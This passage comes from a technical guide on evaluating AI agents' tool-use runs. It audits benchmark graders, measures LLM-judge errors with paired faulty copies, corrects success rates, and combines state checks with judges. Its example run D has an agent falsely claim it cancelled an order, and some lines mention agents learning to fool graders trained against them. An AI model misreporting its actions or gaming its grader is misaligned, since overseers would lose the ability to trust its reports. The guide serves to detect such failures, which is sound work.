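| τ²-bench | Final database and checks on messages | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| BFCL | Calls and environment state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge with a list of expected claims | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge that writes its own criteria | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

Programs and judge models both made many mistakes. The samples are small, so the order of the middle two benchmarks is uncertain. Their 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 8–22% for MCP-Atlas and 15–26% for BFCL.

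A disagreement rate also doesn't show whether a benchmark's scores are too high or too low. The team gives the direction only for τ²-bench, where eight false rejections and three false acceptances made the official score about 4.5 points too low. BFCL's 40 disagreements could make its score up to 20 points too low or too high, or they could cancel out and leave it accurate.

The two τ²-bench cases from section 1 need different fixes. In the flight-cost case, the agent made all five expected calls and the database was correct, but the answer key's total of $1,628 was wrong, so a more tolerant text search would still have failed the run. In the other case, the agent passed without starting either return because no check required the returns. Testing an agent that does nothing would have exposed this before any real agent took the test.

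A grader's stated reason for a failure may not help much in telling real failures from grading errors. In a set of 50 BFCL tasks, the official grader failed 25 runs and labeled 20 of them state mismatches. That label covered missed actions, which are real failures, but also differences in punctuation and in fields unrelated to the request.

The audit used only one agent per benchmark, so it can't show whether a benchmark's errors favour some agents over others, and another agent might have run into different faults. The team doesn't report how often the experts disagreed before adjudication. It also proposes a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which gave it a reason to look hard for faults in the existing ones.

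Vaghasiya and colleagues file the $1,628 case under τ²-bench's retail domain, but it concerns flights. In the original τ-bench, flight requests belong to the airline domain, according to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton HAL's leaderboard for AI agents. Anyone quoting 9.8% as an error rate for retail tasks should first check the case against τ²-bench's own task files. Mixing the domains could matter because Princeton HAL reports known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

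### Labelling real runs

To estimate error rates, a developer needs a random sample of the runs the grader will score. A sample of difficult runs is better for finding faults, but it can badly misstate how common they are. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives an example from text answers. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims. With a neutral follow-up prompt, 67% of the scorer's flags were correct on a sample weighted towards hard cases, compared with 96% on a balanced sample. Both samples were small, and the reference labels came from another model, not people.

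Labellers shouldn't see the grader's verdict, because it can influence their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a judge that checks whether recommended items appear in a catalogue. The labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which the paper reports as a source of bias.

It also helps if labellers decide what a task requires before they see anyone else's list. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, used this method to check SafeActBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents establish the necessary facts before they change anything. For each of 120 cases, two annotators independently listed what the agent had to establish, then compared their lists with the benchmark's, checking for missing requirements, unnecessary ones and valid alternatives. In the shop, an annotator who saw run A first might assume that its two separate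 lookups were required.

The annotators agreed more on whether the evidence supported the action (kappa 0.87) than on whether the agent had established each requirement (kappa 0.74). Even expert labels can be disputed (section 5), so a second person should label at least part of the sample.

### Pairing each faulty run with its original

A grader's fault recall is the share of single-fault copies that it marks as failed. Its verdict recall is the share of successful runs that it passes. A grader can have high fault recall even if it can't detect the faults at all, as Mohammadi (2026) showed in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated refund desk.

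A script handled 100 refund requests correctly. A second program then made 300 faulty copies, 50 for each of six faults, such as skipping the eligibility check or refunding the wrong amount. It changed one step and replayed the calls, so that the tool results matched what the agent had done. Mohammadi then compared the verdict on each faulty copy with the verdict on its clean original:

$$\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i)-f(x_i^0)\big],$$

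where $x_i$ is a faulty copy, $x_i^0$ is its original, and $f$ is 1 if the judge flags a run as faulty and 0 if it doesn't. This is paired discrimination. It is 1 if the judge flags every copy and no original, and 0 if it flags both equally often.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, shown only the request and reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
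| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

By fault recall, the Llama judge is the best of the three, but it flagged nearly everything.

For four of the six faults, the judge that saw only the request and reply received the same text for the faulty copy and its original, because the fault left the reply unchanged. Its fault recall on these four still ranged from 34% to 76%, which makes it look as if it detects some of them quite well, but its paired discrimination on each was zero.

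The variation came from the kind of request. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent correctly escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. Wrong refund amounts can occur only where a refund is due, so most copies with that error contained replies that the judge flagged even without it. Subtracting the overall rates, 61% minus 33%, therefore gives a figure well above the paired result, so each faulty copy has to be compared with its own original.

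The originals should include valid alternatives as well as the reference. Suppose the developer makes the faults in C, D and E in copies of both A and B: a wrong address, a missing cancellation and a missing identity check. Four graders would score as follows:

| Grader | Faulty copies flagged | Discrimination on copies of A | Discrimination on copies of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with A | 6 of 6 | +1.00 | 0 |
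| Whole final database | 4 of 6 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Required writes and identity condition | 6 of 6 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Fails every run | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |

Exact matching would have looked perfect if the developer had made copies only of A, but on copies of B it is no better than a grader that fails every run.

The faults need variety too. One of Mohammadi's faults added one of four invented promises to the reply. The 14B judge that checked every step flagged all eight copies that promised a voucher, but only one of the 42 copies with the other three promises. A test using only the voucher promise would have shown perfect detection. The promises the judge missed included a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription.

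Built faults can also be easier to detect than real ones. Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 requests itself, and a rule-based checker found that it stopped too early in 13 of them. The judge caught 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 that the program had built. The built ones ended with a promise to get back to the customer, while the real ones that the judge missed ended with what sounded like a resolution. The same model was both agent and judge, which may have made the judge more lenient. Even so, built faults are better for finding what a grader can't detect than for estimating how often it will be wrong.

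### Testing valid alternatives

A developer can build valid alternatives by replacing the evidence in a correct run with other evidence for the same fact. Lin and colleagues tested SafeActBench's grading program this way. The program records which facts the agent has established, and about what, before each action. The team collected equivalent paths from real runs and built others, and two reviewers checked that each was really equivalent. The final set contained 175 variants:

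- 32 retrieved the evidence by another route.
- 89 got the same fact from a different tool.
- 25 combined several observations to establish one fact.
- 15 searched for candidates and then identified the right one.
- 14 confirmed a change of state indirectly.

The program initially rejected four valid runs because of a bug in how it handled dates. Two of the runs used another route, one used a different tool and one combined observations. The team fixed the bug before the main evaluation and repeated the tests, and the program then accepted every variant.

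A grader that passes every valid alternative might simply pass everything. To test for this, Lin and colleagues replaced valid evidence with evidence about the wrong thing in 20 runs and with outdated evidence in 30. The program rejected all 50, before and after the repair. In the shop example, the developer could replace get_order(W2) with list_orders, which should pass, and then with a second get_order(W1), which should fail if the policy requires checking W2 before cancelling it.

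The program had a perfect result after the repair, but the team had already used these tests to find the bug, so it may still reject other valid runs. The initial result, about 2% wrongly rejected, is probably a better guide to how it might handle untested kinds of variation.

### Grading the same runs again

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% (55 to 73 of the 95 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent could easily differ by 10 points, and about one pair in twenty would differ by more than 15.

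This doesn't show how unreliable the judge is, because the agent also attempted every task again each time. The judge varied in two ways as well: a model wrote new criteria for each task on every run, and the verdict under given criteria could change. If $S$ is the benchmark's score and $x$ is the set of runs that the agent produced, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\mathrm{Var}\big(E[S\mid x]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid x)\big].$$

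Part of the variance in an agent's score comes from the agent and part from the judge. To measure the judge's part, a developer can save the agent's runs and grade them repeatedly. For example, LiveMCPBench's scores have a total standard deviation of 5.4 points. If regrading gave a standard deviation of 3 points, the judge would account for $3^2/5.4^2$, or about 31%, of the variance. Regrading the same runs with fixed criteria would show how much of the judge's part comes from rewriting the criteria.

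The spread is surprisingly large for a fixed set of tasks. If the outcomes of the 95 tasks were independent, the standard deviation could be at most 4.7 points, and it would be that high only if every task had the same 69% chance of passing. The small excess over 4.7 could be chance. Even so, either the outcomes of most tasks were very uncertain, or something affected many tasks in the same run, such as a tool being unavailable.

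Regrading is also necessary after a software update. Mohammadi ran the 14B judge again two months later with the same instructions but a newer version of the program that runs the model. The judge that saw only the request and reply changed its verdict on 111 of 400 runs, while the one that checked every step changed 8.

Averaging several verdicts reduces random variation but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. When Mohammadi took a majority vote of three verdicts, the grading took three times as long without detecting more faults. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42 cases the judge hadn't flagged the run in any of its three verdicts.

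### Correcting a success rate

Once a developer knows a grader's error rates, a short calculation can correct its scores. Let $\theta$ be the agent's true success rate, $R$ the grader's verdict recall, and $F$ its false-acceptance rate, which is the share of failed runs that it passes. The share of all runs that it passes is then

$$q=\theta R+(1-\theta)F,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{q-F}{R-F}.$$

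Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a grader passes 50% of an agent's runs, with a verdict recall of 0.75 and a false-acceptance rate of 0.05. The corrected success rate is

$$\frac{0.50-0.05}{0.75-0.05}\approx 64\%.$$

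As a check, 1,000 runs would include about 643 successes and 357 failures. The grader would pass 482 of the successes and 18 of the failures, for a total of 500 passes.

The false-acceptance rate is easy to confuse with the share of passes that are wrong. Lin and colleagues reviewed 150 actions that their program had judged to be supported by evidence and 150 that it had judged unsupported. They found three errors in the first group and two in the second. In this sample, the program recognised 147 of 149 supported actions, or 99%, but that figure depends on having chosen equal numbers by verdict. If the program accepted only 20% of actions in normal use, the same error shares would mean that it recognised about 95% of supported actions. A developer who samples by verdict has to reweight the results before using them in the formula.

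The labelled runs also limit the precision of the corrected rate. Suppose the error rates above come from 100 labelled runs, in which the grader passed 45 of 60 successes and 2 of 40 failures, and the 50% pass rate comes from 1,000 other runs. The corrected estimate of 64% then has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. If the 100 labelled runs are a random sample of the same agent's runs, the developer could skip the correction and report their 60% success rate, which has a smaller margin of about 10 points.

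Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a better way to use such a sample, called PPI++:

$$\hat\theta=\bar y+\lambda\,(q-q_{\text{lab}}).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of successes among the labelled runs, $q_{\text{lab}}$ is the share of those runs that the grader passed, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the grader. A weak grader gets little weight, so the estimate depends mostly on the labels. In the example, $\lambda$ would be about 0.6 and the estimate would be $0.60+0.6\times(0.50-0.47)$, or about 62%, with a margin of about 7 points.

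With the older formula, a developer can measure $R$ and $F$ once and reuse them for every new agent. This saves labelling only if the error rates stay the same from one agent to the next.

### When the correction fails

Suppose a grader passes 50% of each of two agents' runs, with an average verdict recall of 0.75 and a false-acceptance rate of 0.05 for both agents. The formula then gives both X and Y a success rate of 64%. But if X often takes unusual routes, the grader's recall might be 0.60 for X and 0.90 for Y. In that case, X's true success rate is 82% and Y's is 53%, a 29-point difference that is lost when the average recall is used for both.

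Some evidence suggests that such differences occur with real agents. Vaghasiya and colleagues' grader rejected none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 66 successes but 4 of Llama 3.1 8B's 41, or about 10%. These were the lowest and highest rejection rates among six agents, so the true difference may be smaller.

Fiedler found that a shared correction can make a comparison worse than no correction. On biology questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimated differences were:

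| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The difference $R-F$, known as Youden's $J$, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing by a $J$ as small as Gemma's magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead.

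On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's $J$ did not clearly differ between them, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. So it isn't safe to assume that a judge's error rates are the same for two models just because no difference was found. These were text answers rather than agent runs, but the calculation is the same.

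A single accuracy figure can hide such differences. In Crayton's balanced sample, the scorer had an overall $F_1$ of 0.92, but it wrongly flagged between 3% and 33% of acceptable answers, depending on how the prompt was worded. With only 48 answers per wording, even that range could be due to chance. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in an error rate of 20–30% takes about 292 labelled cases of the relevant kind in each group. If those cases were failed runs and each took 11 minutes to label, as in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, labelling them would take more than 50 hours per agent, not counting successful runs.

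It can take less work to label both agents' runs on the same tasks and compare the labels. Crayton did this for 300 matched pairs of answers to two prompts. The automatic scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims with one prompt than with the other, while the reference labels showed a difference of only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

The correction can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero. In the shop, the corrected rate would be negative whenever the grader passed a smaller share of runs than its estimated false-acceptance rate. Replacing the negative number with zero would only hide the problem.

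Error rates also go out of date. A developer who trains an agent on the grader's verdicts will probably raise the share of failures that the grader accepts (section 7), so rates from before the training no longer apply. Changes to the tasks, the policy or the judge's instructions can also change the error rates. If new labels for each agent are too expensive, Fiedler advises weakening the claim. The developer can still publish the raw pass rates with the known error rates, but shouldn't rank two agents whose scores are close.

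## Choosing and combining graders

Each grader makes predictable mistakes, so a developer can choose one whose mistakes matter little for the task, or add a check that catches them. The developer can choose by asking the four questions below in order. Most tasks need checks from more than one row.

| Question | Grader it favours | Labour | Computation per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task fix the path? | Reference matching if it fixes every step; conditions on the record if it fixes only some | One checked reference per task, or one condition per rule | Almost none |
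| Can a program inspect the result? | Final-state check | A test environment that resets, and a goal for each task | A copy of the environment |
| Can the developer list every acceptable result? | Whole-state comparison if so; otherwise conditions on the fields that matter | Grows with the number of acceptable results | Almost none |
| What remains for judgement? | A judge limited to the remaining questions | Written criteria, and labelled runs to measure the judge's errors | Model calls, from cents to dollars |

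In the shop, the policy fixes one step, the identity check, so the developer needs only a condition on the record, not a full reference. The shop also has a test database, so a program can inspect the result. A program couldn't do that on a live airline website, so a judge would have to do more of the grading.

The customer's two requests have only one acceptable result, apart from incidental fields such as the reason for cancelling, so two conditions are enough to check it. Checking every change against a list of fields that are allowed to change catches an agent that also cancels order W3. A judge is still needed to assess whether the agent told the customer the truth.

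The developer pays for most of the labour once, but pays for computation on every run. A judge that costs $3 a run is affordable for a test of 200 runs, at $600, but would cost $300,000 for 100,000 training runs. At that scale, spending a few days writing conditions for a final-state check would cost far less.

### What each choice does with the five runs

The judge in this table compares the address with the customer's request but accepts the rest of the agent's report without checking it, as the credulous judge in section 7 does. The combination checks the final state and requires a successful identity check before every other call.

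| Run | Correct? | Exact matching | Required writes | Final state | Trusting judge | Final state and identity condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| C | No | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| D | No | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| E | No | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Only the combination passes A and B and fails the rest. Replacing the final-state check with the required writes would give the same verdicts.

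No vote, average or other rule applied to the four single graders' verdicts can separate B and E, because both runs receive the same verdicts. Exact matching fails them and the other three graders pass them. A majority vote therefore passes both, and requiring a pass from all four graders fails both. To separate them, the developer has to add information about whether the agent checked the customer's identity.

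Both checks still pass if an agent makes exactly A's calls and then tells the customer that it couldn't cancel W2. Catching this error requires comparing the agent's message with the database.

### State checks first, and a judge for the rest

Tool-Veritas, the benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues built after their audit of existing ones (section 8), gives the judge a limited role of this kind. After each turn, programs called gates test the state of the environment, for example whether a record has changed as required. A judge then assesses only what the gates can't, such as the quality of the agent's communication or whether it followed a policy. With gates $g_1,\dots,g_m$ and a judge $J$, a run passes when

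$$g_1\wedge g_2\wedge\dots\wedge g_m\wedge J.$$

The judge can fail a run that passed the gates, but it can't overturn a gate failure. Run D fails because W2 is still active, however convincing its closing message is. This also means the judge can't correct a gate that is too strict.

When a tool call fails, Tool-Veritas also gives the agent a limited chance to read the error and try again before the turn ends. The benchmark records success on the first attempt separately from success after a repair, so a developer can see the mistake without failing the run for it.

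In the test described in section 1, with six models on 70 tasks, Tool-Veritas agreed with experts on 401 of 420 runs and wrongly rejected the other 19. The published counts show that 348 runs passed the gates and 346 passed overall, so the judge changed at most two verdicts, and at least 17 of the 19 false rejections must have come from the gates. The result is good evidence for checking state on these tasks, but it provides very little evidence about the judge's quality.

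The 95.5% agreement rate is higher than the 69–90% the same team found for the four benchmarks it audited. But the tasks and most of the agents were different, and tasks designed around state checks may be easier to grade. Vaghasiya and colleagues present the figure as support for the design, not as a controlled ranking of benchmarks.

The shop should use a program to check any policy rule that a program can test, so run E should fail at a gate. The judge can check the rules that depend on meaning, such as whether the customer really agreed to a cancellation.

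### Checking the record against the state

Some criteria need both sources. To tell whether an agent reported a bank balance correctly, a grader has to find the balance that the tool returned and compare it with the saved report. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe a judge called Sauron that works this way. The developer gives it a list of criteria, and it grades each one as follows:

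1. An investigating model searches the record and the final state, retrieving small portions at a time.
2. It proposes a claim and cites the exact location of the evidence, such as a database field or a tool result.
3. A program checks exact claims against that location. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model call sees only the claim and the cited text.
4. The investigator proposes a verdict, and another check accepts it only if the verified claims support it.

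If the investigator runs out of budget, the criterion counts as unmet. In run D, the agent's statement that it cancelled W2 would prove only that the agent made that claim, so Sauron would have to check the order or find the cancellation call.

To test the system, Sanayei and colleagues built 637 pairs of runs, 49 for each of 13 kinds of fault. Each pair had a faulty version and a clean one. Every verifier in the table below used GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge Gandalf inspects the environment with tools, while the judge Autorubric reads only text. Both received the full record in this version of the test. Archipelago compares the environment before and after the run but doesn't receive the record.

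The last two columns give the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate for two kinds of fault. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means the verifier flagged the clean version more often than it caught the fault.

| Verifier | Faults detected | False alarms | State contradicts the agent's report | Write silently fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Autorubric, with the record | 84% | 13% | −0.94 | −0.20 |
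| Gandalf, with the record | 74% | 7% | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Gandalf had access to both the record and the state but still did badly when they contradicted each other. The verifier also needed to compare the two sources.

Sauron scored at least 0.90 on 12 of the 13 faults, including a missing call, as in run E, and a claim to have done something the agent never did, as in run D. Its lowest score was 0.69, on calls that came too late in the run, where Autorubric scored 1.00. A developer who cares about order should therefore check it with a condition on the record, which costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on a model.

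These detection rates depend on somebody having already written the right criterion, because each test gave the verifier one criterion aimed at the fault in question. If the shop's list doesn't mention the identity check, nothing directs Sauron to look for it. The faults were also artificial, and all the runs came from one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has yet trained an agent against Sauron to see whether the agent learns to fool it.

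On 100 ordinary runs with human labels, Sauron disagreed with the labels on 65 of 2,586 criteria, or 2.5%. Each run had about 26 criteria, so if the errors were independent, about half the runs would contain at least one wrong verdict. Not all wrong verdicts would change the grade of the whole run, since many runs fail several criteria.

In 48 of the 65 disagreements, Sauron applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators did. For example, a report had to give a billing date of May 22, 2026, and Sauron rejected "May 22" because the year was missing. All but three of the disagreements were about what the criterion meant rather than what the agent had done, so clearer criteria would probably help more than a better search for evidence.

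A criterion's wording also affects whether valid alternatives pass. Sauron's instructions tell it to judge the required outcome and not insist on a particular mechanism. But if a criterion requires the agent to call get_order(W2), Sauron has to fail run B to apply it faithfully. Run B would pass if the criterion were "The agent saw W2's status before cancelling it."

Grading the 100 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $298, or about $3 each. Using the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna cut the cost to about 8 cents a run, but the $F_1$ score for finding unmet criteria fell from 0.96 to 0.91. Sauron is hard to justify for checking W2's status, since one database query can do that. It makes more sense for long reports and open-ended requests, where a developer would otherwise have to write a new program for every task.

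### Showing the judge a reference

A reference can also serve as an example instead of a standard to match. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses references this way in a system that creates its own training tasks. A model explores an environment, then writes a task that the explored path would solve. The system extracts a reference solution from that path and runs it to confirm that it works, so the reference requires no human labour.

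When an agent later attempts the task, a judge checks whether its run covers the reference's essential steps, "either directly or through functionally equivalent alternatives". Under this rule, list_orders could replace A's two lookups. But the judge also gives zero to a run with irrelevant or redundant steps unless they are clearly justified. An agent that looks up W2 a second time before cancelling it might therefore score zero for a harmless precaution.

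Zhai and colleagues compared versions of the judge by training agents with them. A simple judge barely improved the agent. Adding the scoring rules helped, and adding the reference helped much more, bringing the agent close to one trained on tasks that people had prepared. This is evidence that a reference makes the reward more useful. It doesn't show how many valid alternatives the judge rejected, because an agent can improve even if its training discourages some of them.

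The most direct evidence suggests that judges can see a reference and still accept other correct paths. In the test of plans in section 5, where the instructions didn't count departing from the reference as an error, Gemini 3 Pro accepted 50 of 54 valid alternatives. But Sun and colleagues didn't report how it judged those 54 plans without the reference, so the test can't show how much the reference affected its judgments of them.

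*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. Six judges scored planned tool calls with and without a reference, and the team compared their scores with a program's. Seeing the reference lowered agreement with the program by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team suggests that these two judges relied too heavily on the reference.

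The comparison can't settle the question because the program is itself a reference matcher, so lower agreement with it could mean a worse judge or a better one. The program scores the choice of tools, the argument names, the position of each call and the coverage of the reference's tools. With A as the reference, it gives run B 0.50, 0.75, 0.20 and 0.75. A judge that rightly gives B full marks on all four would count as only 55% aligned. The program checks the names of arguments but not their values, so it would give run C full marks, and a judge that marked C down for the wrong address would lose alignment.

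The judge's instructions probably make a large difference. *ExpRL* (2026) uses a judge to reward reasoning steps and reserves the top score for a step that "Directly advances the Reference path". A judge applying that wording to tool calls would penalise B's list_orders unless it interpreted "path" generously. AgentEvolver's wording at least allows for equivalents.

A wrong reference is a more serious danger. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that all five models marked physics exam answers more accurately when given official solutions. GPT-5.2's average error fell from 13.1% to 8.3% of the available marks. But when the researchers supplied a deliberately false solution, the judges sometimes gave almost no marks to correct answers that differed from it. The study didn't test agent runs, but a judge shown τ²-bench's mistaken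 total of $1,628 could easily mark down the agent that correctly answered $708.

So a developer who shows the judge run A should check A first, describe it as one of several possible successful runs, and list the shop's requirements separately. The separate list matters because B and E both leave out steps that A includes, two lookups in B's case and an identity check in E's. The judge should fail a run only if it can name the requirement that the difference breaks. To test whether the reference helps on the shop's own tasks, the developer can grade the same valid alternatives and faulty copies with and without it.

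### When graders disagree

A disagreement between two graders is often the cheapest way to find a mistake in one of them. The pattern suggests where to look:

| Disagreement | Possible causes | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching fails the run; the other checks pass it | A valid alternative, like B, or a broken rule that no other check covers, like E | The policy and the steps that differ |
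| The state check fails the run; the judge passes it | A false claim, like D, or a state check that is too strict | The fields that differ from the goal |
| The state check passes the run; the judge fails it | A broken rule or false statement, or a requirement the judge invented | The criterion and the evidence the judge cites |

The developer should settle each question using the source that has the answer. The database shows whether W2 is cancelled, however confident a judge is, and the record shows whether the agent called verify_identity. Neither source can resolve a dispute about what the policy means, so the shop has to decide that.

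The reviewer should read the run before seeing the graders' verdicts (see section 8). Harness Lab, the software that Vaghasiya and colleagues used for their audit, stores human verdicts separately from the benchmark's official labels and keeps the exact version of the grading code. This lets a developer correct the grader, regrade the old runs and see which verdicts change. Overwriting the official label would hide the grader's error and leave it in place for the next run.

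Reviewing disagreements is manageable if they are rare. At the audit's rate of about 11 minutes per task, reviewing 50 disputed runs out of 1,000 takes around nine hours. The developer should also review a random sample of runs on which all graders agree. Without the identity condition, for example, a state check and a trusting judge both pass E, so there would be no disagreement to prompt a review.

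How to handle a disputed run until someone reviews it depends on how the developer will use the grade. For training data, it is usually safest to leave the run out, because losing a success does less harm than including a failure that the agent learns to repeat. A benchmark shouldn't just drop disputed runs, since that could remove more successes from an agent that works in unusual ways. It can instead report two scores, one counting disputed runs as failures and the other counting them as successes. If two agents change places between the two scores, their ranking depends on runs that nobody has reviewed.

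### When to add a new path to the references

Suppose the shop uses exact matching to detect regressions, and a reviewer finds that B was correct. Before adding B as a second reference, the developer should replay it from the original starting state and run both the state check and the conditions on the record. A successful result isn't enough, because an agent could cancel W2 without looking at its status and succeed only because the order happened to still be cancellable. If the policy requires a status check, adding that run as a reference would approve a path that violates the policy.

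Correcting the rule that rejected B is often better than adding B as a reference. If the grader accepts any lookup that returns the necessary information, it will also accept many paths that nobody has seen yet. A new reference accepts only one more sequence, so the grader would still reject B's calls with the two writes swapped, which is also a valid order. Adding references makes most sense when the workflow allows only a few routes, or when the developer wants varied examples to show a judge.

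If a path leads to a different final state, such as the other cheap replacement in section 4, the shop has to decide separately whether to accept that result. If it does, the developer has to add the result to the state check as well, or the run will still fail.

After adding a new path, the developer should make faulty copies of it and confirm that the grader rejects them. The developer should then regrade every agent's stored runs, because scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

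Searching for new paths can also introduce bias. If a developer reads only the rejected runs of a favourite agent, the paths added to the reference set will all come from that agent. Its score will rise while other agents' valid alternatives continue to fail. Reviewing the same share of rejected runs from every agent avoids this. References also need checking whenever the tools or the policy change, since a previously valid path may now skip a required step.
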